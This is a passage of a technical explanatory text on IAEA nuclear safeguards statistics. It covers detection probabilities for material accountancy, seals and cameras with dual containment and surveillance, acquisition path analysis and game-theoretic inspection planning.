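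The single MUF − D test still does better in both plants when the State chooses the worst split:

| Worst-case detection probability | Item checks and MUF − D | Item checks, D and MUF |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel plant, 1,500 kg of uranium | 93% | 90% or less |
| Mixed oxide fuel plant, 8 kg of plutonium | 41% | 23% or less |

The figures for the separate tests are upper limits because the manual covers only 16 splits for each plant, and the State might find a better one. The comparison also slightly favours the separate tests because they have a higher false alarm rate. The manual's results imply rates of about 5.6% at the uranium plant and 2.7% at the mixed oxide plant, compared with 5% and 2.5% for the MUF − D test.

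The two methods have different worst splits. Against the split that is worst for MUF − D at the uranium plant, the separate tests miss the diversion 5.3% of the time, while MUF − D misses it 7.0% of the time. Inspectors comparing two plans should therefore find the worst diversion strategy for each plan and compare those results, rather than test both plans against one strategy.

### Measuring the product of a fuel plant

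The MUF − D test depends on how accurately inspectors can measure what leaves the plant. In *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (1981), Reardon, Mullen and Harms examined this for model uranium fuel plants that process 200, 400 or 600 tonnes a year. They set the goal quantity at 75 kg of uranium-235, in 2,500 kg of uranium at 3% enrichment, and planned inspections for a detection probability of 95%.

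They found that the MUF − D test usually fell short of the planned probability unless the plant was small or the measurements were very good. Errors in verifying the product were the largest source of uncertainty, but scrap and waste also contributed significantly.

A rough calculation shows why. Reardon and colleagues assumed a 1% systematic error for the instrument that inspectors use on finished fuel assemblies. If the error lasts all year at a plant that ships 200 tonnes of uranium annually, it adds up to 2,000 kg. Even with no other errors, a test with a 5% false alarm probability would have only a 35% chance of detecting a loss of 2,500 kg. At a plant that ships 600 tonnes, the chance would be 11%.

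Inspectors can measure fuel pellets much more accurately before the operator loads them into rods. With an error of 0.1%, the product of the 200-tonne plant would contribute only 200 kg of measurement error. But this accuracy applies only until the pellets are loaded. Reardon and colleagues concluded that if the State removes part of the uranium after that, inspectors probably cannot detect it without another measure, such as surveillance.

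### Searching for the worst split

When all the sampling plans use the same β, it makes little difference how the State divides large and medium falsifications among the strata, but it matters when one stratum has a higher β. In an IAEA example, the State hides 60% of the goal amount through such falsifications. If β is 0.05 in every stratum, the item checks have an 83% chance of detecting them. If practical limits force inspectors to accept β = 0.5 in one large stratum, the State can take the full 60% from that stratum, and the chance of detection falls to 34%.

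In a real plant, each stratum has different items and instruments, so the worst split is harder to find. A computer might start with one split and keep making small changes that lower the detection probability. Bevill and colleagues found that this can fail, because the calculation may stop at a split with a lower detection probability than similar splits but not the lowest overall. Sudden jumps also complicate the search. For example, a cylinder with 60 kg of uranium-235 can supply 0.8 SQ, so taking more requires a second cylinder.

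They therefore searched the whole range of splits. For their enrichment plant, they considered 100 possible amounts for each of the three strata, discarded those with no advantage to the State, and evaluated all 810,000 remaining combinations in 15 seconds. A faster method combines two strata at a time and keeps only the best options for the State. The speed matters for larger sites because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of strata.

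The split with the lowest detection probability, 11.2%, has the State almost empty one enriched cylinder and take the remaining 0.2 SQ from the depleted uranium. A recalculation from the same parameters gives about 13% for the State's best diversion from a single stratum, so splitting the material gives the State a small advantage. The search only considers certain amounts and may miss a slightly better split for the State, so the true minimum may be slightly lower than 11.2%.

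### Simulating inspections

All these calculations simplify how States remove material and how instruments respond. In *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation* (2021), Gazze, Aghara and colleagues tested some of these simplifications by simulating inspections. Their model takes typical IAEA inspection data, such as the number of items, the number of measurements of each kind and the instrument errors, and estimates the detection probability that inspectors achieved.

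They considered removals of up to two SQs. For bulk material, they increased the removal in steps of 0.01 SQ. For items such as fuel elements, they used the smallest piece a State could realistically take, such as one plate or pin. They first confirmed that the model agreed with the IAEA's standard calculations, then changed the assumptions.

When Gazze and colleagues dropped the assumption that a State takes the same amount from every falsified item, the effectiveness of partial defect measurements became considerably more complex to calculate. They also questioned whether instrument readings follow a normal distribution. They used a handheld gamma-ray spectrometer, the HM-5, to measure research reactor fuel elements as they removed plates one by one, then fitted curves to the results and used those curves in place of the normal distribution. They describe their results as early ones that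 could help make inspections more effective.

A simulation also has its own random error, which depends on the number of trials. Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model*, control this error by running trials in batches until the standard error of the detection probability is small enough.

They demonstrated this with a pond of 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, each with 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium. To obtain 8 kg, a State could take all the pins from four assemblies or two pins from each of 192. Inspectors check 100 assemblies, 75 with devices that view Cerenkov light and 25 with a tomograph that can image the pins. The sample has about a 15% chance of including at least one of the four empty assemblies. It would almost certainly include some of the 192 altered ones, but an instrument would still have to detect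 that two pins were missing. The simulation ran batches of 2,000 trials until the standard error fell to 0.2 percentage points.

Annadevula and colleagues then combined the results for different strata by multiplying their non-detection probabilities. In one example with ten strata, the State takes material from two of them. The detection probabilities there are 0.5 and 0.6, with standard errors of 0.002 and 0.0025. The combined probability is:

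1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.6) = 0.80

Its standard error is about 0.0015. They obtained this figure both from a formula and from a simulation with 100,000 trials.

This small error reflects only the precision of the simulation. It does not account for possible dependence between the two strata, which could arise if inspectors use the same miscalibrated instrument in both. Unless the strata are assumed to be independent, the individual probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 allow a combined detection probability anywhere from 0.6 to 1, and running more trials would not narrow that range.

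## Seals, cameras and the rule of independent devices

The calculations so far assume that inspectors measure some of the material at every inspection. With containment and surveillance (C/S), they can measure it once and then rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has changed it. For some material, they have little alternative. According to Richter's *Containment and Surveillance*, a survey for the European Safeguards Research and Development Association (ESARDA), much spent fuel now sits in thick-walled casks that nobody intends to open for periodic inventories.

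### Keeping an earlier measurement valid

Suppose inspectors check 88 of the 200 plutonium containers in January, find nothing wrong, and seal the door of the store. The seal is meant to leave evidence if someone opens the door, not to keep anyone out. In July the inspectors return and examine the seal, the wire or cable that attaches it, and the walls and door of the store. If all are intact, the January result still applies, and the inspectors have what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge.

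Inspectors also need to know that the seal is the one they attached. The IAEA's most common seal is a small metal cap with random scratches on its inner surface. Staff photograph the scratches before installation and compare them with those on the seal that comes back to Vienna. An electronic seal sends pulses of light through a fibre-optic loop and records when anyone opens or closes the loop, so inspectors can compare those times with the operator's records.

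Cameras are more useful than seals where operators have to enter the area. According to Richter, inspectors set the time between images well below the fastest removal time, so that at least two images capture any movement and show its direction. For example, if the fastest removal takes 20 minutes, a camera that takes an image every five minutes will capture it at least four times. One memory card can hold over 40,000 images, so inspectors use software to pick out those with movement in the parts of the scene that matter.

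C/S also leaves any mistake in the original measurement uncorrected. If the State had emptied four containers before January, the sample of 88 had about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Finding the seal intact in July does not raise that chance, however often inspectors check it. Measuring a new random sample of 88 would take more work than checking the seal, but it would raise the chance to about 99%, provided that the instruments can detect an empty container.

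### Why the result is not a probability

The IAEA judges a C/S result acceptable, not acceptable or inconclusive. A broken seal can make the result not acceptable. According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, a result may be inconclusive because of a normal operation the operator declared in advance. None of these results has a detection probability attached.

Richter's explanation is that the probability of detecting diversion can be quantified only where inspectors periodically measure inventories and flows to determine material unaccounted for (MUF). The IAEA used to aim for such a figure, but facilities with only qualitative checks, or none, don't have one. He adds that the figure means little at very large processing plants, where accountancy is weak, and that C/S becomes more important at both kinds of facility.

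Gonçalves, Funk and Richter conclude in *The ESARDA Working Group on Containment and Surveillance* that a quantitative mathematical approach is not conceivable, because seals and cameras yield "non-quantifiable results involving some degree of subjective judgement".

Inspectors can calculate whether a camera will record a movement of a given length, and they can estimate how often equipment breaks down. It is much harder to estimate how often a reviewer will recognise a diversion that resembles routine work, or how often a skilled State could interfere with a device without leaving evidence. Inspectors can't derive these probabilities from random selection, as they do in item sampling, because the State chooses how to evade containment and surveillance. There is also no set of past diversions from which to estimate a success rate.

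### Attempts to measure performance

At first, one aim of ESARDA's working group on C/S was to quantify the assurance that C/S gives, both alone and in combination with material accountancy (Crutzen, 1980, *Report on the Work of the ESARDA Working Group*). The group had already decided on a procedure for quantifying the assurance from C/S alone. About 30 years later, Gonçalves and his co-authors rejected a quantitative approach when writing about the same group's work.

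Ellwein, McCord and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Evaluation of Containment and Surveillance Safeguards System Performance*, calculate a detection probability as a function of how much material the State takes and over what period. For each amount and period, they look for the strategy most likely to escape detection. Their method also accounts for false alarms and equipment reliability. For one mathematical form of instrument performance, the State's best strategy was to remove material at a uniform rate.

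The method combines performance figures for individual devices, which it takes as inputs. If analysts can only guess that a camera would reveal 80% of removals, the calculated probability for the whole system is also a guess. Searching for the worst strategy can still show which path out of a plant has the weakest coverage, even when the exact percentages are uncertain.

In late 1988, an IAEA advisory meeting accepted that it could not express the detection performance of C/S in terms comparable to the accountancy criteria. According to Yellin and Walford, it recommended methods for comparing devices and systems against defined safeguards functions instead. An expert group met in Vienna in October 1989 to consider two such methods, one from the IAEA and one from Walford, a member of the ESARDA group.

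ESARDA later tried a scoring method on seals for the lids of spent fuel casks. Gonçalves and colleagues report scores for the IAEA's metal seal, a fibre-optic seal without electronics called COBRA, and an electronic seal called VACOSS. A seal received 1 for good performance, 0.5 for satisfactory performance and −1 for failing a requirement:

| Requirement | Metal seal | COBRA | VACOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
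| Wire thinner than 7 mm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inspectors can verify it on site | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Works between 0°C and 80°C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Works in a strong radiation field | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Inspectors can read it remotely | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Records the time of events | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Reports its own condition | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | −1 | −1.5 | 4.5 |

VACOSS scored highest by a wide margin even though it failed the radiation requirement and would need periodic replacement. Adding the scores allowed its convenience to outweigh that failure. Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledge that they had not worked out how to compare factors as different as cost, staff exposure to radiation and reliability. None of the seven requirements concerns how likely the seal is to reveal tampering, so the totals can help inspectors choose equipment but cannot be used as a detection probability.

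### Dual C/S

Where inspectors cannot easily remeasure material, they add a second device. The 2001 glossary distinguishes a backup of the same type, which keeps the system running if the first device breaks down, from dual C/S. Dual C/S is stricter because the two devices must be functionally independent and each must cover every plausible diversion path.

The distinction affects how often the system gives an acceptable result. Suppose each device has a 2% chance of breaking down between inspections, and the breakdowns are independent. With a backup camera, inspectors lose all their images only 0.04% of the time. But the IAEA's definition of an acceptable dual result requires both devices to have worked, which happens 96% of the time, compared with 98% for one device. The second device makes a diversion harder to hide but increases the number of results that need follow-up.

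The case for dual C/S rests on a principle from SAGSI, the expert group that also proposed the 1977 detection goals. As Yellin and Walford report it, inspectors would not need to remeasure material if its C/S gave sufficient assurance against every realistic means of defeat, but SAGSI did not define "sufficient".

In 1990, Drayer, Sonnier and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and the Harwell laboratory in Britain examined how two devices might provide that assurance. Their paper, *Redundant and independent containment and surveillance systems*, covers material that is hard to reach and stocks that are too large to remeasure easily. They argued that redundant and independent systems would make safeguards information more reliable and could reduce the need for remeasurement. They described possible equipment and example systems, but left the inspectorate to decide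 how much equipment was enough for a given plant or type of material.

Dual C/S then became part of the IAEA's Safeguards Criteria for 1991–1995, which set out the checks inspectors had to carry out at each type of facility. Larrimore, who helped draft the criteria, recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that experience with dual C/S in the first two years was positive. By 1996 the IAEA had refined the rules for it. The criteria remain in use in some States, including those with older agreements that cover only specified items.

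The operator of the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, for example, combined radio-frequency seals with cameras to monitor nuclear material for both the IAEA and the US authorities. *Implementation of a Dual Containment/Surveillance System*, an account of this work, stresses that successful plans must cover failure modes and staff habits as well as equipment design. Operations and technical staff needed to understand the safeguards requirements before they changed the system, because routine work could otherwise interrupt the collection of evidence even when both devices were working properly.

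### How much remeasurement it saves

The amount of measurement that dual C/S saves depends on how many items inspectors would otherwise measure and how many they still remeasure. Richter writes that the IAEA periodically remeasures a small, randomly selected percentage of the material under C/S. The glossary entries on dual C/S give no figure for the saving.

Suppose inspectors would normally check 88 of the 200 plutonium containers, but after an acceptable C/S result they check only ten, or 89% fewer. If the State has emptied four containers since the last full check, the ten measurements have about a 19% chance of including at least one of them. To bring the overall detection probability up to 90%, the seals and cameras would have to detect about 88% of the diversions that the small sample misses, and the IAEA has no way to calculate whether they do.

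The small sample is still valuable because its chance of success does not depend on the seals or cameras. A State that found a way past both devices would face the same 19% risk of detection, as long as it could not predict which containers inspectors would draw. Random remeasurement therefore provides the statistical independence that nobody can demonstrate for two C/S devices. Three separate draws of ten, all made after the diversion, would raise the chance of including an emptied container to about 46%.

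### What the rule secures

Functional independence is an engineering rule. To apply it, designers list the ways each device could fail or be tampered with, then choose two devices whose lists have no entry in common. No single listed cause can then remove both sources of evidence. The rule is practical where detection probabilities are unavailable, because designers do not need to know how likely each cause is.

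Inspectors can multiply two devices' chances of missing a diversion only if the misses are statistically independent. Suppose each device would miss a certain diversion 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, both devices miss it 4% of the time. Now suppose an overlooked common cause makes both miss it 5% of the time, and their other misses are independent. Each device still misses it 20% of the time overall, but both miss it about 7.4% of the time. Adding more devices with the same weakness could not bring that figure below 5%.

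A common cause of failure can lie outside the devices. The seal on a door and the camera facing it both depend on the walls being sound. Richter warns that even a perfect seal cannot maintain continuity of knowledge unless inspectors know that the containment is intact. When he wrote, they mostly checked it by eye, and he said the subject "still lacks sufficient attention". Facilities usually specify the design of the containers they use, so the IAEA has to deal with many types that were not designed with its inspections in mind. ESARDA members have tested laser scanning to confirm that stored containers have not moved, and laboratories have studied it for checking container surfaces.

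Two devices that work properly may also both fail to detect the same false declaration, as in the transport flask example at the beginning. The rule against shared failures does not address this problem.

The 2022 glossary says less about the rule than the 2001 edition did. Both say that the IAEA normally applies dual C/S where verification is difficult, to increase confidence and reduce re-verification. But the 2022 entry omits the requirement that two functionally independent devices, with different failure modes, cover each plausible diversion path. Its chapter on C/S also no longer defines acceptable, not acceptable and inconclusive results. The shorter text is not evidence that the IAEA has abandoned the rule, since the glossary has no legal force and does not set out inspection procedures.

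### The digital camera failures of 2000

In the late 1990s the IAEA replaced its film and videotape cameras with digital systems that all used the same electronic module, the DCM-14. The module digitised, stored and authenticated the images, and let the agency assemble systems for different sites from standard parts. *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, describes the failures that followed. The IAEA had installed more than 200 units by the time the paper was written.

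Field trials had produced only one failure in 170 unit-months (the number of cameras multiplied by the months each had run). The IAEA approved the equipment in July 1998. Over the next year, some units changed the dates and times on their images or lost their settings. The designer suspected a timing circuit and released new firmware in December 1999. Between March and June 2000, upgraded units began to fail in the same way.

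Investigators tried magnetic, electrical and communication tests, but none reproduced the fault. In August 2000, the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany exposed a camera to neutrons and saw the full range of symptoms. Neutrons can disturb the contents of memory chips and processors without physically breaking them. The IAEA's specifications and test criteria had not mentioned radiation, so the designer had not allowed for it. During 2000, the agency installed cameras in places with high neutron levels.

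The field trials had therefore not measured reliability under the conditions at those sites. One failure in 170 unit-months corresponds to about a 2% chance of failure over three months. If every camera had the same chance and failed independently, two cameras of the same type would fail together 0.04% of the time. If instead all the failures occurred at the tenth of locations with the most radiation, each camera there would have a 20% chance of failing. The average would still be 2%, but pairs would fail together 4% of the time at those locations and 0.4% overall, ten times the original estimate.

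In ESARDA's later scoring trial, the electronic VACOSS seal also failed the requirement to work in a strong radiation field. Pairing it with a DCM-14 camera may therefore not give a true dual system in such a field, because radiation could affect the electronics of both, even though the camera records images and the seal monitors a fibre-optic loop. The metal seal is less convenient, but it met the requirement and would be the better one to pair with the camera there.

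Pepper and colleagues list four possible remedies, none of which they consider ideal: moving the electronics away from the radiation, shielding them, using more resistant circuits, or redesigning the system to survive frequent disturbances. The US support programme for the IAEA spent over $500,000 finding and correcting the problems, in addition to what it paid for independent testing.

They also recommended that the IAEA identify reliable standard components and use fewer types, to reduce the cost of maintenance, training and re-verification after failures. But a fault in a shared component could affect every device that uses it. The IAEA can keep most of the savings by standardising within each type of device while making sure that the two devices in a dual system do not depend on the same part. To do this, it needs accurate records of each unit's components. Pepper and colleagues called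 for such records because repairs and upgrades had left the IAEA with many versions of the same equipment.

### Protecting the independence of the evidence

In a vulnerability assessment, assessors look for ways someone could alter, remove or replace safeguards data. The IAEA often asks outside laboratories to do this for equipment that runs unattended. For example, an Australian team assessed the DCM-14. For a new adhesive seal, the agency had designers and assessors work in turn, so that each version could correct weaknesses in the last.

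Richter recommends that assessors examine the whole system, not only its encryption or authentication. This is especially important for dual C/S, because separate assessments could find both devices secure but overlook a cable, power supply or maintenance procedure that they share. An assessment can reveal such a link and lead to its removal, but it does not give the probability that assessors have missed another one.

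Data authentication only lets inspectors check that data came from a particular camera or seal and that nobody has changed them. The device attaches a cryptographic code to its data to make this check possible. If it attaches the code at the source and keeps its own copy of the data, the cables and computers that carry the data matter less. Richter notes that the IAEA can then use commercial equipment there and let outside contractors repair it. A computer shared by two devices may fail without destroying either device's evidence.

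Authenticating an image does not show that the operation in it was the one the operator declared. Authentication can also make devices dependent on each other if they use the same method. Developers planned to give a new radiation monitor an authentication method similar to that of the DCM-14. This made the two easier to use together, but a weakness in the shared method could have affected both the images and the radiation data.

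Some cameras record only when a radiation monitor or an electronic seal signals an event. This leaves reviewers fewer images to check, but the camera then depends on the other device to start it. If the camera also records at regular intervals, inspectors still have some images when the other device breaks down.

The IAEA's 2022 glossary uses the term "joint use equipment" for equipment the IAEA shares with States, regional inspectorates and operators. The IAEA must authorise each specific use of it. If a security-critical component has been compromised, the IAEA cannot authenticate the resulting data or use them to reach its own conclusions. Gonçalves and colleagues list suitability for joint use among the design goals of the camera meant to replace the DCM-14 systems.

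Two inspectorates can save money by sharing a camera, and each can still judge the images for itself. But they have only one independent source of evidence, because both will miss a removal that the camera fails to record. Their separate reviews do protect against a mistake or bias by one of the reviewers.

At certain sites, operators, rather than inspectors, attach electronic seals to spent fuel casks while a camera records the procedure and the seal and video systems exchange data. This spares inspectors a visit and some exposure to radiation, but the camera images become part of the evidence that the seal was attached correctly. If the images from that day are unusable, inspectors have less reason to trust the seal later, even if it has worked perfectly since.

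### When a seal or camera fails

If someone breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency, the State normally has to notify the IAEA by the fastest means available. The agency then follows the procedure in its plan for that facility. It may find an innocent explanation in the operator's records or in data from another device, but if doubt remains, inspectors have to verify the material.

The amount of work after a device fails depends on how much material it covered. If an accident breaks the seal on one container, inspectors may need to remeasure only that container. If a single seal on the door protected all 200 containers and inspectors have no other evidence, they have to check 88 for a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg. If the store had five separately sealed rooms with 40 containers each, a failure in one room would require 18 checks. Dividing a store this way reduces the number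 of checks needed when a seal fails, but does not make any seal more reliable.

Remeasurement is hardest for the material that most needs dual C/S. The operator may have to move casks or reopen equipment, and some measurements may no longer be practical. Pepper and colleagues concluded that no equipment would run for years without failures, so the IAEA needed a contingency plan. Electronic devices that regularly report their own condition help, because staff can repair a fault before the gap in coverage becomes longer than the detection time. No choice of devices can prevent a State from openly ending surveillance, as Iran did when it removed IAEA cameras.

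Gaps in the records are best found before material becomes inaccessible. The IAEA's newer near-real-time systems compare the operator's declarations with data from seals, cameras and other equipment as work proceeds. When the records are complete and agree, the system can notify the operator that an irreversible step, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut, may go ahead. If records are missing or disagree, inspectors can still measure the fuel before the canister is closed.

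## Acquisition path analysis for a whole State

A State that got spent fuel past the seals and cameras would still have to separate the plutonium and turn it into metal, perhaps at a site the IAEA has never seen. Each step gives the agency another chance to detect the programme. But a State that finds one route well guarded can look for another, so the agency also has to plan its checks for the country as a whole, which it does with acquisition path analysis. An acquisition path is a sequence of steps by which a State could obtain one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal.

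### The State-Level Concept

The Safeguards Criteria of 1991 applied the same way to every country. According to Larrimore, critics called them too prescriptive and inflexible, and States with large nuclear programmes felt inspectors visited them too often. The criteria also offered little protection against secret plants like those in Iraq before 1991.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the alternative, the State-Level Concept. Under it, the agency considers all of a State's nuclear activities and capabilities together, within the limits of that State's safeguards agreement, and then writes a plan for the State, called a State-level approach.

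In 2014 the IAEA had such plans for 53 States. All of them had an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places. The agency had also concluded that all nuclear material in each State remained in peaceful use.

According to *IAEA Safeguards System Implementing the State Level Concept*, the agency introduced the term "State-level concept" to its Board of Governors in its safeguards report for 2004. The IAEA had already used path analysis in the 1980s to write the Safeguards Criteria, but it listed only the resulting activities, not the reasons for them. Inspectors could therefore complete the list without knowing whether they had achieved its purpose. In a State-level approach, the agency specifies what it wants to detect and, where possible, more than one way to detect it.

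### From paths to inspections

Analysts start by listing every technically plausible path, without judging whether the State intends to use it. Jeong and Lee, in *Comparative Analysis of Acquisition/Diversion Path Analysis Methodologies for Safeguards-by-Design Implementation*, give five kinds of step:

- producing uranium at home that is not yet pure enough for full safeguards to apply
- diverting declared material
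- producing or processing undeclared material at a declared site
- producing or processing it at a secret site
- importing it secretly

For each step, the agency sets a technical objective, which is a statement of what it wants to detect. One of the IAEA's examples starts with spent fuel and ends with plutonium metal. It passes through a hot cell, a shielded room where workers handle highly radioactive material by remote control:

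| Step | Technical objective | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Take spent fuel from a declared reactor | Detect the diversion of fuel assemblies | Material accountancy, inspections |
| Separate the plutonium in a declared hot cell | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Checks of the building against its declared design, inspections |
| Turn the plutonium into metal | Detect undeclared conversion anywhere in the State | Open-source information, visits under the additional protocol |

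The agency then ranks the objectives, giving more weight to those that address steps the State is technically able to carry out, those that involve material close to weapons use, and those that the agency's own measures can achieve. It also considers how many paths an objective covers. If five paths pass through the same hot cell, checks there protect against all five.

The ranking determines how many inspections take place each year (frequency) and how much inspectors do at each one (intensity). For example, they might visit a reactor four times a year and check enough fuel assemblies each time for a 50% detection probability. An annual plan turns these figures into scheduled visits and analyses.

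### Performance targets and Pathfinder

A performance target sets how well the agency should be able to detect a particular step. *The Role of Performance Targets in Safeguards*, a paper for a 2018 IAEA symposium, argued that the agency needed ways to plan effective safeguards and to judge afterwards whether it had met its goals. In its research plan for that year, the IAEA (2018) listed among its 15 most important needs the ability to derive frequencies and intensities from performance targets and to determine detection probabilities.

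The agency has since developed a software tool called Pathfinder. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The group of IAEA staff responsible for a State uses the tool to carry out the path analysis and apply the agency's standard coverage goals. To meet a coverage goal, which applies to a whole path, the group uses Pathfinder to assign performance targets to the technical objectives for the individual steps. The tool then gives the minimum frequencies and intensities of the safeguards measures that would meet those targets.

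The paper's abstract does not give the rule for turning a path goal into step targets, or state whether Pathfinder multiplies non-detection probabilities across steps. The rule could greatly change the inspection effort. For a 90% chance of detecting a three-step path, a planner who multiplied the probabilities would need about 54% at each step, because 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 is about 0.1. A planner who did not want to assume independence would need 90% at one of the steps. If that step were the diversion of plutonium from the store of 200 containers, the 54% target would require 35 checks and the 90% target 88.

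Targets for detecting secret sites may be frequencies rather than probabilities. Arno (2022) wrote in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* that IAEA presentations up to then suggested targets of this kind, such as how often staff carry out a particular analysis. A requirement to study satellite images four times a year is easy to plan and audit, but it cannot be used in the product rule until someone estimates how likely those four studies are to reveal a secret plant.

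### Combining the steps of a path

The spent fuel path can illustrate the calculation. Let the detection probabilities be 0.5 for the diversion, 0.2 for the reprocessing and 0.5 for the conversion. These figures are hypothetical. If the misses are independent, the probability of detecting the path is:

1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.80

Without that assumption, the combined detection probability is only guaranteed to be at least 0.5, the highest probability for any single step. It could be as high as 1, because the three probabilities add up to more than 1.

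Separate random draws for the fuel assemblies and the dates of hot cell visits can justify part of the independence assumption, as they do for strata. But the IAEA might look seriously for conversion at a secret site only after noticing that fuel was missing. In that case, most detections at the third step would occur when the first step had already succeeded, so the third step would add little to the total detection probability.

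A single error in judgement can also affect the detection of several steps. The same staff assess all the information about a State, so if they wrongly believe that the State cannot work with plutonium, they may dismiss signs of both reprocessing and conversion. A second source of information would help only if that belief did not affect how they interpreted it.

Detecting the conversion step may leave governments too little time to respond. If only the first two steps can be detected early enough, the detection probability falls from 0.80 to 0.60, even when the misses are independent. A path goal therefore needs a time limit as well as a percentage.

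### Random inspection dates

Some evidence disappears before the next inspection. Suppose a State misuses the hot cell and the traces last 30 days. Inspectors make four visits a year on independent random dates, and each visit during those 30 days has a 70% chance of identifying the traces. The probability that any one visit detects the misuse is 0.7 × 30/365, or about 5.8%. For all four visits, the detection probability is:

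1 − (1 − 0.058)⁴ ≈ 0.21

This calculation assumes that the visits also fail independently. If a trick that defeats one visit always defeats the others, the probability is about 20% instead of 21%. The difference is small because two visits rarely fall within the same 30 days.

If the State knows the dates, the four visits may detect nothing. With a visit every 91 days, it can start the day after one visit and finish two months before the next. The detection probability is then zero, even though the inspectors and their instruments are just as good.

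Fixed visit dates are better than random ones when evidence lasts longer than the gap between visits. If the traces last 100 days, at least one quarterly visit will fall within that period, so the detection probability is at least 70%, compared with about 57% for four random visits. Inspectors can therefore use scheduled visits to look for missing fuel assemblies and random visits to look for short periods of misuse.

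Random dates are not enough if the State can count the visits. After the fourth visit, it knows there will be no more that year. There is a 71% chance that all four will happen by the end of day 335, leaving at least 30 days for undetected misuse. *Inspection and crime prevention* describes a family of game-theory models for this problem, in which an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods.

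The simplest case has two periods and one visit. The State gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 if inspectors catch it, and gets 0 if it complies. Let p be the probability that inspectors use their visit in the first period. A State that violates immediately can expect (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. A State that waits can expect p, because it can violate safely in the second period if inspectors have already used the visit, and comply otherwise. The inspectors do best by making the two expected gains equal, which happens at p = 1/3. If they used p = 1/2 instead, the State could raise its expected gain from 1/3 to 1/2 by waiting.

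*Recursive Inspection Games* models inspections over any number of periods and visits. It shows that if the inspector can commit to the equilibrium strategy, the inspected party will act legally as long as inspections remain, so the remaining weakness is the time after the last visit.

Inspectors can remove that weakness by not fixing the number of visits. Each day, they could decide at random whether to visit, with a 4/365 chance of doing so. The average would still be four visits a year and the detection probability about 21%, but the State could not use past visits to predict future ones. The disadvantage is an irregular workload, with no visits in about 2% of years.

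A detection probability of 21% is close to the IAEA's low verification level. A 50% probability would require 12 independent random visits a year, and 90% would require 39. Random visits are more likely to detect misuse if the State has to repeat it. If the State needs four separate 30-day periods of misuse to obtain enough plutonium, the chance of detecting at least one is about 60%.

The notice period also matters, because a State may be able to remove evidence before inspectors reach it. In 2014 the IAEA reported arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 States. Some operators also send "mailbox" declarations, which are time-stamped electronic records that they cannot take back. The agency checks some of these at random, so an operator who wants to falsify a record has to do so before learning whether anyone will compare it with the material.

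### Accountancy across several plants

A State can also divide a diversion among plants, so a detection goal for each plant does not guarantee the same detection probability for the whole country. In a 2015 paper in the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management, the safeguards consultant Jonathan Sanborn described a method for assessing safeguards effectiveness and applied it to material accountancy for a whole State.

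For example, take three plutonium plants where the inspectors' estimate of missing material has a standard deviation of 2.4 kg. At a 5% false alarm probability, each plant could detect a loss of 8 kg with a probability of 95%. But testing all three in this way would give about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the total at 5%, inspectors could use stricter thresholds at each plant, or add the three estimates and test the sum. If the plants' errors are independent, the results are:

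| How the State takes 8 kg | Separate tests | Test of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| All from one plant | 89% | 61% |
| 2.7 kg from each plant | 40% | 61% |

Testing the sum gives the same protection however the State divides the loss among the plants, just as it does when inspectors add balances over time. The test is less effective if the plants share measurement errors. If all three used the same faulty calibration standard and had no other errors, the standard deviation of the sum would rise from 4.2 to 7.2 kg and the detection probability would fall to 30%.

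Item sampling is easier to combine across plants because the rule for dividing a diversion among strata also works for dividing it among sites, under the same conditions.

### A game between the State and inspectors

The IAEA has to decide how to divide its effort among paths, since improving coverage of one leaves less for another. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, a 2014 IAEA symposium paper by Listner, Canty and colleagues, treats this problem as a game. It represents the State's options as a graph, in which points are forms of material and arrows are processes that turn one form into another. Software then finds every path to weapons-usable material.

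Experts grade each process from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The average of the three grades is the length of the step, and the sum of its steps is the length of a path. If l₁ is the length of the shortest path, the value to the State of succeeding on a path of length l is:

d = l₁/l

The shortest path therefore has a value of 1, and a path twice as long has a value of 0.5. Averaging the grades can hide an obstacle, because a process graded 3, 0 and 0 counts the same as one graded 1, 1 and 1, even if the 3 stands for a technical problem that the State can't solve.

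The State chooses a path or complies, and the inspectorate chooses which technical objectives to pursue. To find the non-detection probability β for a path, Listner and colleagues multiply the non-detection probabilities for all its steps, which assumes that the misses are independent. If b is the State's loss when inspectors catch it, its expected payoff is:

dβ − b(1 − β)

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Either side may choose at random among several options.

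A small hypothetical example shows how this works. Path 1 is the spent fuel path, with a length of 3 and a value of 1. Path 2 has a length of 4 and a value of 0.75. The IAEA can afford one of two inspection plans:

| | Probability of detecting path 1 | Probability of detecting path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 80% | 20% |
| Plan B | 30% | 70% |

Suppose the State loses 1 if inspectors detect a violation and 0.2 if a false alarm occurs while it complies. The IAEA loses 1 for an undetected violation, 0.5 for a detected one and 0.2 for a false alarm. The false alarm probability is 5%.

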